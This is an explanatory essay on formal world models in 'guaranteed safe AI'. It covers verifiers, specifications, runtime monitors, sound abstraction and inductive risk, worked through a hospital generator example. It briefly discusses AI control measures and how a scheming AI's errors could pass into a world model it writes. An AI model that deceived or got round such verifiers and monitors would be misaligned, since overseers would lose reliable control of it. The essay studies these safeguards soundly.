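# Modelling assumptions and human or AI judgment in formal world models

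## Formal world models and the dispute over their assumptions

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions change its surroundings, precise enough for a computer to reason over. Engineers write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and epidemiologists write them for the spread of disease. In AI safety, the term is associated with a particular proposal for keeping a powerful AI system from acting on the world directly. A program would first check the system's outputs against a world model and a written standard of acceptable outcomes, and only the outputs that passed would take effect.

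In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grouped several versions of this proposal under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They start from the limits of testing, which can reveal unsafe behaviour but can't quantify the remaining risk when it reveals none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to have a quantitative safety case that outsiders can inspect, as regulators already require for nuclear power plants.

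Such a case needs a world model, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. People disagree about whether those decisions improve on the judgment they replace.

### World model, specification, verifier

Suppose a hospital has three backup generators and an AI system proposes their maintenance schedule. A bad schedule could leave the hospital without power during an outage, so the hospital requires a program to approve each schedule before it takes effect.

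The world model predicts what would happen as a result of a given output. Here it takes a proposed schedule and returns the chances that the generators will start when the mains supply fails. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for enough detail to express the safety specification, so the model need not describe the whole hospital. The specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. The hospital's specification sets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that all three generators fail to start in a power cut. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally settle such limits by collective deliberation.

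The verifier is the program that checks whether a proposed schedule meets the specification according to the world model, and its result is the guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative result) to level 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the verifier samples the possible cases and can determine how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read.

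The hospital's evidence is a log of 100 test starts without a failure. The specification requires a failure probability that can be compared with 1 in 10,000. Somebody must choose how to derive that probability from the log, because the three-part design does not specify a method.

### What "relative to the model" means

Dalrymple and colleagues add a formal definition that shows what a guarantee covers. The AI system's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has seen and done so far. The world model, *m*, maps each state of the world and each action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller list possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, which is called nondeterminism. A specification ψ assigns every pair (π, *m*) a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes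 if the result lies in a permissible range.

The verifier's only inputs are the policy and the model, not the generators themselves. If the model has no fuel tank, the verifier will approve the same schedules whether the diesel is clean or contaminated.

To narrow this gap, the definition requires the model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, the model should also be a sound abstraction, meaning a simplified model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. But the verifier cannot enforce these requirements by itself, because checking that a model covers the world needs a second description of the world to compare it with.

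Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for models that are slightly wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification over *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, a policy that is certain to meet the specification in the model has at least about a 90% chance of meeting it in reality. The arithmetic is sound, but the value of ε must come from outside the proof.

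### A ladder of world models

How much to trust a model depends partly on who wrote it and who has examined it since. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on six levels by how much safety each would grant "if successfully implemented", so the ranking does not account for how likely success is at each level.

| Level | World model | Who writes it | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and in the AI system's design | Nobody | Nobody; there is no model to read |
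| 1 | A black-box simulator of the world | A training process | Nobody can read it; people can only test its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models (descriptions of what influences what, with probabilities attached) | A training process | People test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans wrote, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several | People or machine learning, or both | Human experts in the field, in full |
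| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | People or machines | A proof checker, against the physics; people still answer for the physics and the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | Nobody; only the specification is left to review |

A model's level depends more on how it is audited than on who wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning one whose variables take random values. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The same program can therefore move up a level because an expert has audited it, which is reasonable only if experts who audit such programs find their flaws.

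They put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which is odder, because level 5 has no world model and an engineer's model of an aircraft's surroundings does not ordinarily come with a proof from physics. Level 3 seems to fit most of them better. The hospital would probably also be at level 3, with an engineer reading a page or two of code about generators.

Even at Level 4, the hospital would still have to rely on judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that someone must infer from data. Likewise, someone must infer the state of a starter motor from data. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker models of the people around it. Its guarantee then depends on the weaker models wherever they affect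 the outcome.

### Explicit assumptions or a relocated problem

One objection to relying on formal world models is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that this objection would count against every safety method, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". They give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention and so appears to have a failure rate below one in a million miles. That inference assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. If they become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, the figure no longer holds. The test can be run without stating this assumption, but a developer who had to supply a world model would have to include assumptions about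 other drivers, which a regulator or anyone else could then challenge.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends its position against later criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is a perfect representation, but argues that a model must be accurate and need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model cannot predict the temperature. Ammann doubts that the approach needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones. Ammann also wants people to be able to audit the models, and so opposes handing world modelling over to AI entirely, since an AI's mistakes or scheming would then pass into the model.

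One critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer must now persuade everyone that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent that effort on threat modelling, which means naming what might go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds would still keep formal methods as part of a portfolio.

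Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann's reply quotes at length, makes the related point that any proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land or that a defective transistor would not crash the software.

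These positions are closer than their tone suggests, because a problem can move and also become easier to see. An exchange about DNA synthesis shows both. Hatfield-Dodds had ridiculed the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that must prove its products safe for humans, on the ground that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the idea, replied in a comment under Ammann's post that the machine would not need to prove this. A biosafety board, for example, would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing off the list. The reply answers the objection to the proof, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's description, because the board must now settle the hard biological question.

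Ammann's own example is more ambitious. Ammann argues that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect a human by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pairing would let the virus in. The check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts. The assumption here can be stated in one sentence (a virus infects people only by that route), and any virologist can challenge it, as the defenders promise. But the guarantee depends entirely on that assumption, and a proof checker cannot test whether it is true.

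The argument that every method needs assumptions shows that critics cannot escape them by refusing to model, but not that anyone will examine written assumptions better than unwritten ones. A hospital manager who approves a schedule after looking at 100 clean starts is making a bet, and everyone at the hospital knows it. A certificate that reads "no more than 1 in 10,000" also rests on a bet, but it is easier to mistake for a measurement.

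Ammann and the 2024 paper both propose a runtime monitor, a program that watches the deployed system and switches to a safe fallback when observations depart from the model's predictions. A sceptical commenter under Ammann's post objected that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless, but the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor is there to detect when it is wrong. A stronger objection is that the monitor can detect errors only from events that have already happened. Routine tests might show it that a generator is becoming unreliable, but the hospital's main concern is all three failing in a real power cut, and a monitor that first detects the model's error at that moment is too late to help the patients.

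### Where trust settles when proofs become cheap

The largest public attempt to build this architecture has since changed course. ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made much sense to pay a dedicated team to train specialised ones. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann has since taken over as programme director and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

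Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. It gave up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers and turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application. It also dropped the technical area for machine learning, leaving two, Tooling and Applications.

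The sentence most relevant to the dispute concerns human oversight. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully. The trust base is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that no machine has checked. Ammann also acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and asks how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect. For climate science, epidemiology and similar fields, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model can still be false.

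So ARIA, whose programme was founded on the defenders' idea, now sees the difficulty roughly where Hatfield-Dodds did. Hatfield-Dodds took it as a reason to work on something more direct, whereas ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

Work from late 2026 supports the description, whichever conclusion one prefers. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write every proof and every line of code for a set of checking programs, while a human reviewed only the specifications. The programs exposed defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, some of which had wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. Philipp's system also stops the agents from altering a specification after review, but Philipp acknowledges that reviewers can still approve a wrong specification, which is then frozen along with the right ones. *From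 Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that careful review and testing of specifications matter more now that AI writes the proofs.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem ran into the same limit at a larger scale. *ProofStudio* (2026) recounts how they used the AI model Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash, subject to stated assumptions and input bounds. Anthropic listed the adequacy of its specifications and machine models among the limits of the result. Even some builders of verified world models now use the critics' language. According to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), verifying the program an AI plans with does "not so much remove that gap as relocate it", and the remaining errors lie in the specification and in perception, the step that turns the world into the program's symbols.

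These cases are favourable because software runs on machines that people designed and documented, whereas no manual gives the probability that a particular generator will fail next winter. AI systems have also begun to write world models, but it is easier to get a program that runs than a faithful model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 AI-written models of games passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly.

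## How to tell when a modelling choice is a judgment

Many of the decisions in a world model are too dull to argue about. Whoever writes the hospital's generator model must store time in hours or in minutes, and every schedule gets the same verdict either way. The same person must also turn 100 clean test starts into a failure probability, and there the verdict can depend on the method. A builder or auditor needs a way of telling these decisions apart before spending a week on the wrong one. Four questions do most of the work:

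1. Are there several options that informed people could defend?
2. Does the evidence settle which of them is right?
3. Does the certified result change when one option replaces another?
4. Do the costs of a mistake fall on different people depending on the option?

A modelling choice is a contestable judgment if several options are defensible, the evidence doesn't settle which to use, and the choice can change the result. Asking who bears the risk or expense of each option then shows what kind of judgment it is. Two engineers may disagree about a formula when the same patients bear the risk either way. But if one option puts the risk on patients and another puts the expense on the hospital, the engineer who chooses is also deciding whose interests count for more.

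The questions come from a dispute among philosophers of science, going back to the late 1940s, about whether scientists can do their work without making value judgments. Most of the defences a modeller might give for a model have already come up in that dispute.

### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers had long agreed that values influence which problems scientists study. The usual view was that such decisions come before the science and leave its methods untouched. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, offered an argument about the methods themselves:

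1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner pointed out that anyone would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anybody there had consciously framed the problem that way. The danger Rudner described, of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence, is now called inductive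 risk.

The argument also applies to a verifier. It either proves a bound or fails to, but the numbers that go into the proof come from people who had to accept them on limited evidence. Rudner's clearest example is the significance level, the risk of error a statistician agrees to run. According to a textbook of the time that Rudner quotes, the common levels were 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and custom was the only reason for them.

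The choice among those three levels changes whether the hospital gets its certificate. Suppose the engineer treats the three generators as identical and assumes that they fail independently (a doubtful assumption if they share a fuel tank). For each level α, the engineer solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = α to find the highest failure probability *p* at which 100 clean starts in a row would have at least probability α. The chance that all three generators fail is then at most *p*³, which the verifier compares with the limit of 1 in 10,000.

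| Risk of error the engineer accepts | Bound for one generator | Bound for all three | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.95% | 0.26 in 10,000 | Pass |
| 1% | 4.50% | 0.91 in 10,000 | Pass |
| 0.3% | 5.64% | 1.80 in 10,000 | Fail |

The generators and the log are the same in every row. Statisticians have defended all three levels, and no number of test starts could show which is correct, because the choice depends on how much error somebody will tolerate. If the engineer is too lenient, patients could be harmed in a power cut. If the engineer is too strict, the hospital pays for more tests or a better generator, perhaps with money it would have spent on patients in other ways. So the significance level is a contestable ethical judgment, although it looks like a technical setting.

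### Report the probability and let others decide

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey argued that they should instead state how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The harm from wrongly accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe depends on whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. Suppose the batch has a 99.9% chance of being safe. If infecting a child is 10,000 times as bad as protecting one is good, the doctor needs a probability above 99.99% and should refuse the batch. If the ratio for a monkey is only 100, the vet needs a little over 99% and should use it,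 so no single verdict suits both. Jeffrey adds that adopting the strictest standard does not help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for AI, in which the world model supplies the probability and the specification sets the tolerable risk. If Jeffrey is right, the modeller can avoid making ethical judgments, and the critics' objections apply instead to whoever sets the tolerable risk.

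Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Philosophers now call the risk of error in the probability itself second-order inductive risk. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for this view of science and granted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

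An engineer who followed Jeffrey would give the hospital board the whole table instead of one row. That would be more honest, and the board could use it well. But a verifier needs one bound, or a rule for combining several, and whoever supplies the rule still makes the choice.

### Choices made before the verdict

Rudner wrote about the risk of error in accepting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the same risk arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

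Douglas's best case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and that regulators relied on for years. Its results depended on whether slides of female rats' livers showed tumours. Pathologists reread the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three readings gave different tumour counts. In 1990 seven pathologists used a new classification meant to make things clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted, and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

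A pathologist who calls every borderline slide benign will miss some tumours, which may leave the public with weak regulation, while one who calls them all malignant will report tumours that are not there, and industry will pay for unnecessary rules. Blind reading would normally be the remedy, since any bias would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike. Blinding could not work here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline slides came from those groups.

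The hospital's log could contain a borderline case, like the borderline slide. Suppose one of the 100 generator starts succeeded only at the second attempt, and the technician recorded it as a start. If the engineer counts it as a failure instead, the bound for one generator at the 5% level rises from 2.95% to 4.66%, the bound for all three rises to 1.01 in 10,000, and the certificate narrowly fails. The verifier could not detect this problem, because it receives only a count, not the technician's recollection of the start.

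Interpreting results carries the same risk. In the Dow study, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the controls, and some toxicologists took this as evidence of a threshold below which dioxin does not cause cancer. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to 1 rat in 100, a group of 50 would contain no cases about 60% of the time. The apparent threshold might only reflect the small number of rats. Douglas finds both interpretations plausible, and the choice between them determines whether a regulator can name a completely safe dose.

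Douglas concludes that Jeffrey's division of labour leaves decision-makers without what they need. They receive a final probability without being told about the risks scientists took on their behalf in producing it. Scientists also carry authority, so others act on what they report. Douglas does accept that the consequences of an error stop mattering when its chance is small enough, a limit that matters to an auditor with finite time. Evidence can therefore settle a choice without being conclusive, as long as the remaining doubt is too small to change anyone's decision. Whether it is that small depends on the stakes as well as the data.

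### Choices that nobody can trace

An auditor can find one odd log entry, but Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2009 that climate models contain so many judgments, each built on earlier ones, that nobody can separate them any more. Winsberg later developed the argument, and Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* sets it out in steps.

Climate scientists often estimate the probability of, say, two to three degrees of warming by running many models and looking at how the projections spread. The spread, and therefore the probability, depends on decisions modellers made over decades, such as which physical process to add next and how to simplify it. Many of these decisions were "epistemically unforced", meaning that no purely scientific reason made one option better than all the others. Winsberg holds that social values settled these decisions. For example,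 modellers put more effort into surface temperature than into the height at which air pressure falls to a certain level, because people care more about the temperature. The order of the additions also matters, since an early simplification can rule out a later one.

Scientists may be able to correct for the value judgments behind a choice of method. Suppose a laboratory must choose between two tests for a disease in rats. The sensitive test catches 95% of sick rats but also flags 20% of healthy ones, while the strict test catches 80% and flags 5%. The choice may well reflect which mistake the laboratory considers worse, but a scientist who knows the error rates can allow for them. If half the rats are sick, a positive result means an 83% chance of disease on the sensitive test and a 94% chance on the strict one. Each figure is correct for its test, so the laboratory's preference has not distorted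 the scientist's beliefs.

Winsberg accepts that this Bayesian correction (using the known reliability of the evidence to update a probability) works in the laboratory, but denies that anyone can perform it for a climate model. Whoever did so would have to know how each modelling choice affected the result, and other people made most of those choices. Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg go further, claiming that climate scientists cannot tell how much each component of a model contributes to its successes and failures (quoted in O'Loughlin 2023, *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*).

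These choices can also harm some people much more than others. *Value management and model pluralism in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2021) lists the origins of 23 models in one international comparison. Seven came from the United States and none from Africa or South America. Tuning a model to do well in one place often makes it less accurate in another, so people far from the modellers may get worse warnings of floods and droughts. Jebeile and Crucifix think the concept of inductive risk is too narrow here, because it covers only the management of errors and leaves out whose concerns the model was built to address. A model can be inadequate for somebody's purpose without containing a false statement, a danger called representational risk.

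### What the defenders reply

Parker accepts that many choices in climate modelling are unforced, but doubts that values usually decide them. A team may add a process because it already has the code, because its members are experts on it, or because a leading laboratory did so first. Majszak's *Beyond values* adds that tacit knowledge and intuition can also settle such choices. Both are right not to assume a political motive behind every parameter. But the motive hardly matters for an audit. If the hospital's engineer chose the 5% level because it was the software's default, the certificate still depends on that choice and the patients still bear the risk. This is why the four questions cover the options and their effects, not the modeller's reasons.

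Parker's other point, which is more useful to a builder, is that exact probabilities for the climate imply more knowledge than anyone has, and that coarser statements are less sensitive to modelling choices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses terms such as "likely", meaning a probability of at least about 66%. In 2007 it judged warming "likely" to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models' projections. This range was often wider than those to which single studies had assigned 90% probability. A somewhat different set of models would often have led to the same statement.

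The same holds for a guarantee when the results are far from the limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, all three rows of the hospital's table would pass, and nobody would need to argue about significance levels. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the range of 0.26 to 1.80 per 10,000 includes both passing and failing values, so reporting it does not tell the hospital what to do. The same choice can therefore be a contestable judgment under one specification and a harmless convention under another, and an auditor has to repeat the test whenever the limit changes.

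Some climate modellers raise a different objection, which Gavin Schmidt put to Winsberg at a climate science conference, according to a philosopher's post for the Rotman Institute. Schmidt argued that features such as cyclones emerge in a climate model from the interaction of many low-level equations. Modellers cannot foresee how a parameter will affect these features, so they cannot tune the cyclones to alarm the public. The philosopher notes that Winsberg had not accused anyone of this, but finds a better argument in Schmidt's reply. Since people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, modellers would have no duty to weigh consequences they cannot foresee.

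That may clear the modellers of blame, but it does not make the result depend any less on their choices. If anything, it supports the claim that nobody can trace those choices. An auditor does not need foresight to find out whether a choice changes the result, because they can swap the option and run the model again. With three generators, this takes almost no time. A climate model runs too slowly for anyone to try every combination of options, which is a real practical obstacle.

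*Simulation models and probabilities* (SIMULATION, 2022) offers a stronger Bayesian defence. It argues that complex simulations do not rule out Bayesian methods merely by being opaque, and that social values have a negligible influence on the probabilities. Where that is true, it answers the critics. But someone has to check for each model whether the influence is negligible, and in the hospital's case the significance level alone changes the bound by a factor of seven. A Bayesian would drop the significance level and compute a single probability from the log, but that requires choosing a starting probability, or prior.

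Others defend Jeffrey by asking scientists to be frank about their uncertainty. Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions if they word their findings carefully, and offers the IPCC as the model. The example is awkward now, because the IPCC's sixth assessment, which Majszak quotes, acknowledges that social values are implicit in many of the choices behind climate information. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate results. The hospital's engineer faces a similar constraint, because the verifier accepts only one number.

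Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports that most philosophers who specialise in the subject think the ideal of value-free science is untenable, and finds that recent defences of it generally fail. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, claim that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. This claim bears directly on verification. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, is more reserved, and calls inductive risk a powerful criticism of the ideal but not a complete refutation.

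*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the most practical position in the dispute. It argues that Jeffrey's division of labour can work where the choice of method adds very little uncertainty of its own and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported probabilities. Climate science does not meet these conditions, but a world model of a chip with a complete manual might. The hospital's model does not meet them because it has only 100 test starts and a limit of 1 in 10,000. Collecting more starts would help it more than refining the proof.

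### Whether a judgment in a model is the same judgment

Critics of formal world models say that the modeller makes the same contestable judgments that an AI system would otherwise make case by case. To test whether the judgments are the same, suppose the hospital can use its AI system in two ways. In one, the system reads the generators' records each week and approves or rejects a schedule. In the other, somebody sets a fixed failure probability in a world model, and a verifier uses the model to approve or reject the schedule.

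The critics are mostly right about content. With or without a formal model, someone or something must decide how far to trust 100 clean starts. The two kinds of judgment do not overlap completely, though. The weekly reader can react to a technician's note that the diesel smelled odd, while a model with no fuel tank cannot take the note into account. But the weekly reader can approve a schedule without estimating a failure probability. The model cannot run without one, so its builder at least has to face the question that Rudner feared the bomb's designers had never asked.

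The hospital's setup determines whether the model and the schedule have the same author. If engineers write the model, people who did not propose the schedule are judging it. If the AI system that proposes the schedules also writes the model, its blind spots affect both, and the equivalence the critics claim nearly holds in this respect.

Fixing a failure probability in March prevents anyone from loosening it in November because the only available schedule is a poor one, as they could with a weekly judgment. This works only if the builder chose the number before seeing the verdict. An engineer who tries all three significance levels and keeps one that passes has made a case-by-case judgment and presented it as a rule. A fixed number also goes out of date, for example when a contractor replaces a generator in June.

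Everyone who uses a model also gets the same judgment, which Jeffrey would have disliked. He thought acceptance "once for all" was unfair to the doctor or the vet, and his alternatives were to give both a bare probability or make a separate decision for each. Uniformity also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 200 hospitals copy one generator model, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that its central assumption is wrong. Then either all 200 certificates rest on a false assumption or none do. If 200 engineers judged separately, each with a 1 in 10 chance of error, about 20 would be wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the shared model can fail at every hospital in the same storm. It is also easier to repair, since one correction fixes all 200 certificates. The contrast is weaker for AI than for human engineers, because copies of the same AI system are likely to make the same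 mistake at all 200 hospitals.

The best argument for the model is that people can read it. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgments a scientist made and which others were possible. A line of code that sets the accepted risk of error at 1% comes close to that, since any reader can ask why it is not 0.3%. A weekly verdict from an AI system may come with an explanation, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes what produced the verdict. The model's advantage shrinks as models grow. Climate models consist entirely of readable code, yet Winsberg complains that the choices in them are untraceable. Even in a short model, a reader can see only the choices that were written down, so the code need not show that the hospital's engineer left out the fuel tank.

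## Choosing what the model represents and what it leaves out

The hospital's engineer listed three generators and gave each a failure probability, but left out the fuel tank without deciding to, and nobody noticed. Modellers settle much of a model's content this way, before they write any number that a reader of the code could question. They settle which features of the world become variables, how finely to divide each one, which variables can affect one another, and which uncertain events get a probability and which are only listed. To keep these decisions separate from the statistical ones, the example from here on assumes everyone agrees that each generator fails to start 1 time in 100.

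### Which variables, and how finely divided

The hospital's specification limits the chance that all three generators fail to start. An engineer could model this with a single outcome variable, power, which is either on or off. But one generator might power only intensive care and the operating theatres, with a second needed for the dialysis unit. If each generator fails independently with probability 0.01, the chance that fewer than two start is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. The certificate would correctly give 1 in a million for a total blackout, but the dialysis unit's risk of losing power would be about three times what the hospital considers acceptable.

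Rewriting the specification alone would not protect them. A specification can refer only to what the model represents, and in this model one running generator and three are the same state. Somebody would have to split the variable into more values before anyone could write a limit for the dialysis unit.

Defining success as "starts" is a similar decision that is easy to miss. The model counts a generator that starts and stalls ten minutes later as a success, although patients need power for hours. The engineer probably chose "starts" because the log records test starts.

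Merging states has advantages too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, though the model's predictions may be less accurate. Modellers also have to leave out some detail, because an engineer who tried to represent every bolt would never finish.

### Sound abstraction and its price

Dropping detail is safe if the result is still a sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define in a footnote with these ingredients:

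- *f*: X → ΔX describes the real system. For each real state in X it gives a probability distribution over the next state (ΔX is the set of all such distributions).
- *a*: X → 𝒫A links each real state to the simplified states in A that may describe it (𝒫A is the set of all subsets of A).
- *g*: A → ΔA is the simplified model, which gives for each simplified state a distribution over the next one.

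The abstraction is sound if *f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*, with the functions composed from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step (*f*) and the modeller then simplifies the result (*a*). On the right, the modeller simplifies first and the simplified model then takes a step (*g*). The sign ⪯ means that every outcome possible on the left is also possible on the right. The simplified model must therefore allow everything the real system can do, and it may allow more, which engineers call over-approximation.

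A starter battery makes this concrete. Suppose that a generator with a fresh battery fails to start 0.5% of the time, that one with a battery just above 12.4 volts fails 1% of the time, and that one with a nearly flat battery fails 20% of the time. The engineer merges all voltages above 12.4 into one state, "charged". If "charged" carries a failure chance of 0.5%, the model is unsound, because a real generator near the cut-off fails twice as often as the model allows. If "charged" carries every failure chance from 0.5% to 1%, the model covers both cases. (The footnote's *g* returns a single distribution, so this repair relies on the fuller definition, in which a model can return a set of them.)

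An engineer can leave batteries out to simplify the model. The model must then also cover the case where a battery is nearly flat, so the bound on the probability of a total blackout becomes 0.2³, or 80 in 10,000. This model is sound, but the verifier rejects every schedule, including excellent ones. In the extreme case, the engineer writes a model in which any state can follow any other. That model is a sound abstraction of every hospital, and its soundness can be proved in one line, but it cannot certify any schedule because it always allows a blackout.

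Separating "charged" from "weak" brings the bound for well-kept batteries back down to 1 in a million, but it assumes that a battery that reads above 12.4 volts never behaves like a weak one. Some old batteries read normally and then collapse when the starter motor draws on them. Each refinement of this kind removes behaviours from the model, and whoever makes it has to decide that those behaviours do not happen, or happen too rarely to matter. A soundness proof can't settle this alone, because it requires a description of the real system, *f*, and the only description anybody has of an ageing battery is another model.

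Ammann's virus check is a similar example from biology. It is an over-approximation, since it also blocks some helpful gene therapies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* refines the check because Ammann considers binding to human cells too broad a measure, as many valuable drugs also bind to them. The next step would be to collect antibodies against each suspicious protein and refuse synthesis only where no antibody can be found. This would make those drugs available to doctors again, but somebody would have to judge that an antibody that works in the laboratory will also work in a patient.

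Models can also be useful without being sound. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. A wrong prediction in table tennis only loses a point, and according to Ammann the model was good enough to beat most humans, although nobody had certified a bound on its error.

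### Failures that share a cause

Leaving out a link between variables can change a result more than merging states does. If the generators fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is a hundredth of the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure probabilities in the same way to explain how redundancy strengthens a safety case, on the condition that the failures are independent. Their examples are a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor and a group of AI models that screens for malicious inputs.

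Three generators in one basement seldom meet that condition. They may share a fuel tank, a flood, a bad batch of filters and a technician. Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model, described by Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part with a common cause, βλ. If β is a tenth, each generator's 1 in 100 consists of 0.009 for its own faults and 0.001 for faults that stop all three. The chance of a total blackout is then

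0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 10 in 10,000. That is ten times the limit and a thousand times the answer for independent failures.

The two models also lead to different purchases. With independent failures, a fourth generator would cut the risk to 1 in 100 million. With β at a tenth, the risk stays at about 10 in 10,000 however many generators are bought, so the hospital would do better to buy a second fuel tank.

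An engineer who leaves shared causes out of the model assumes that β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, is zero. The hospital meets its limit only if β is below about 1%. The engineer cannot check this from the log, because it contains no failures.

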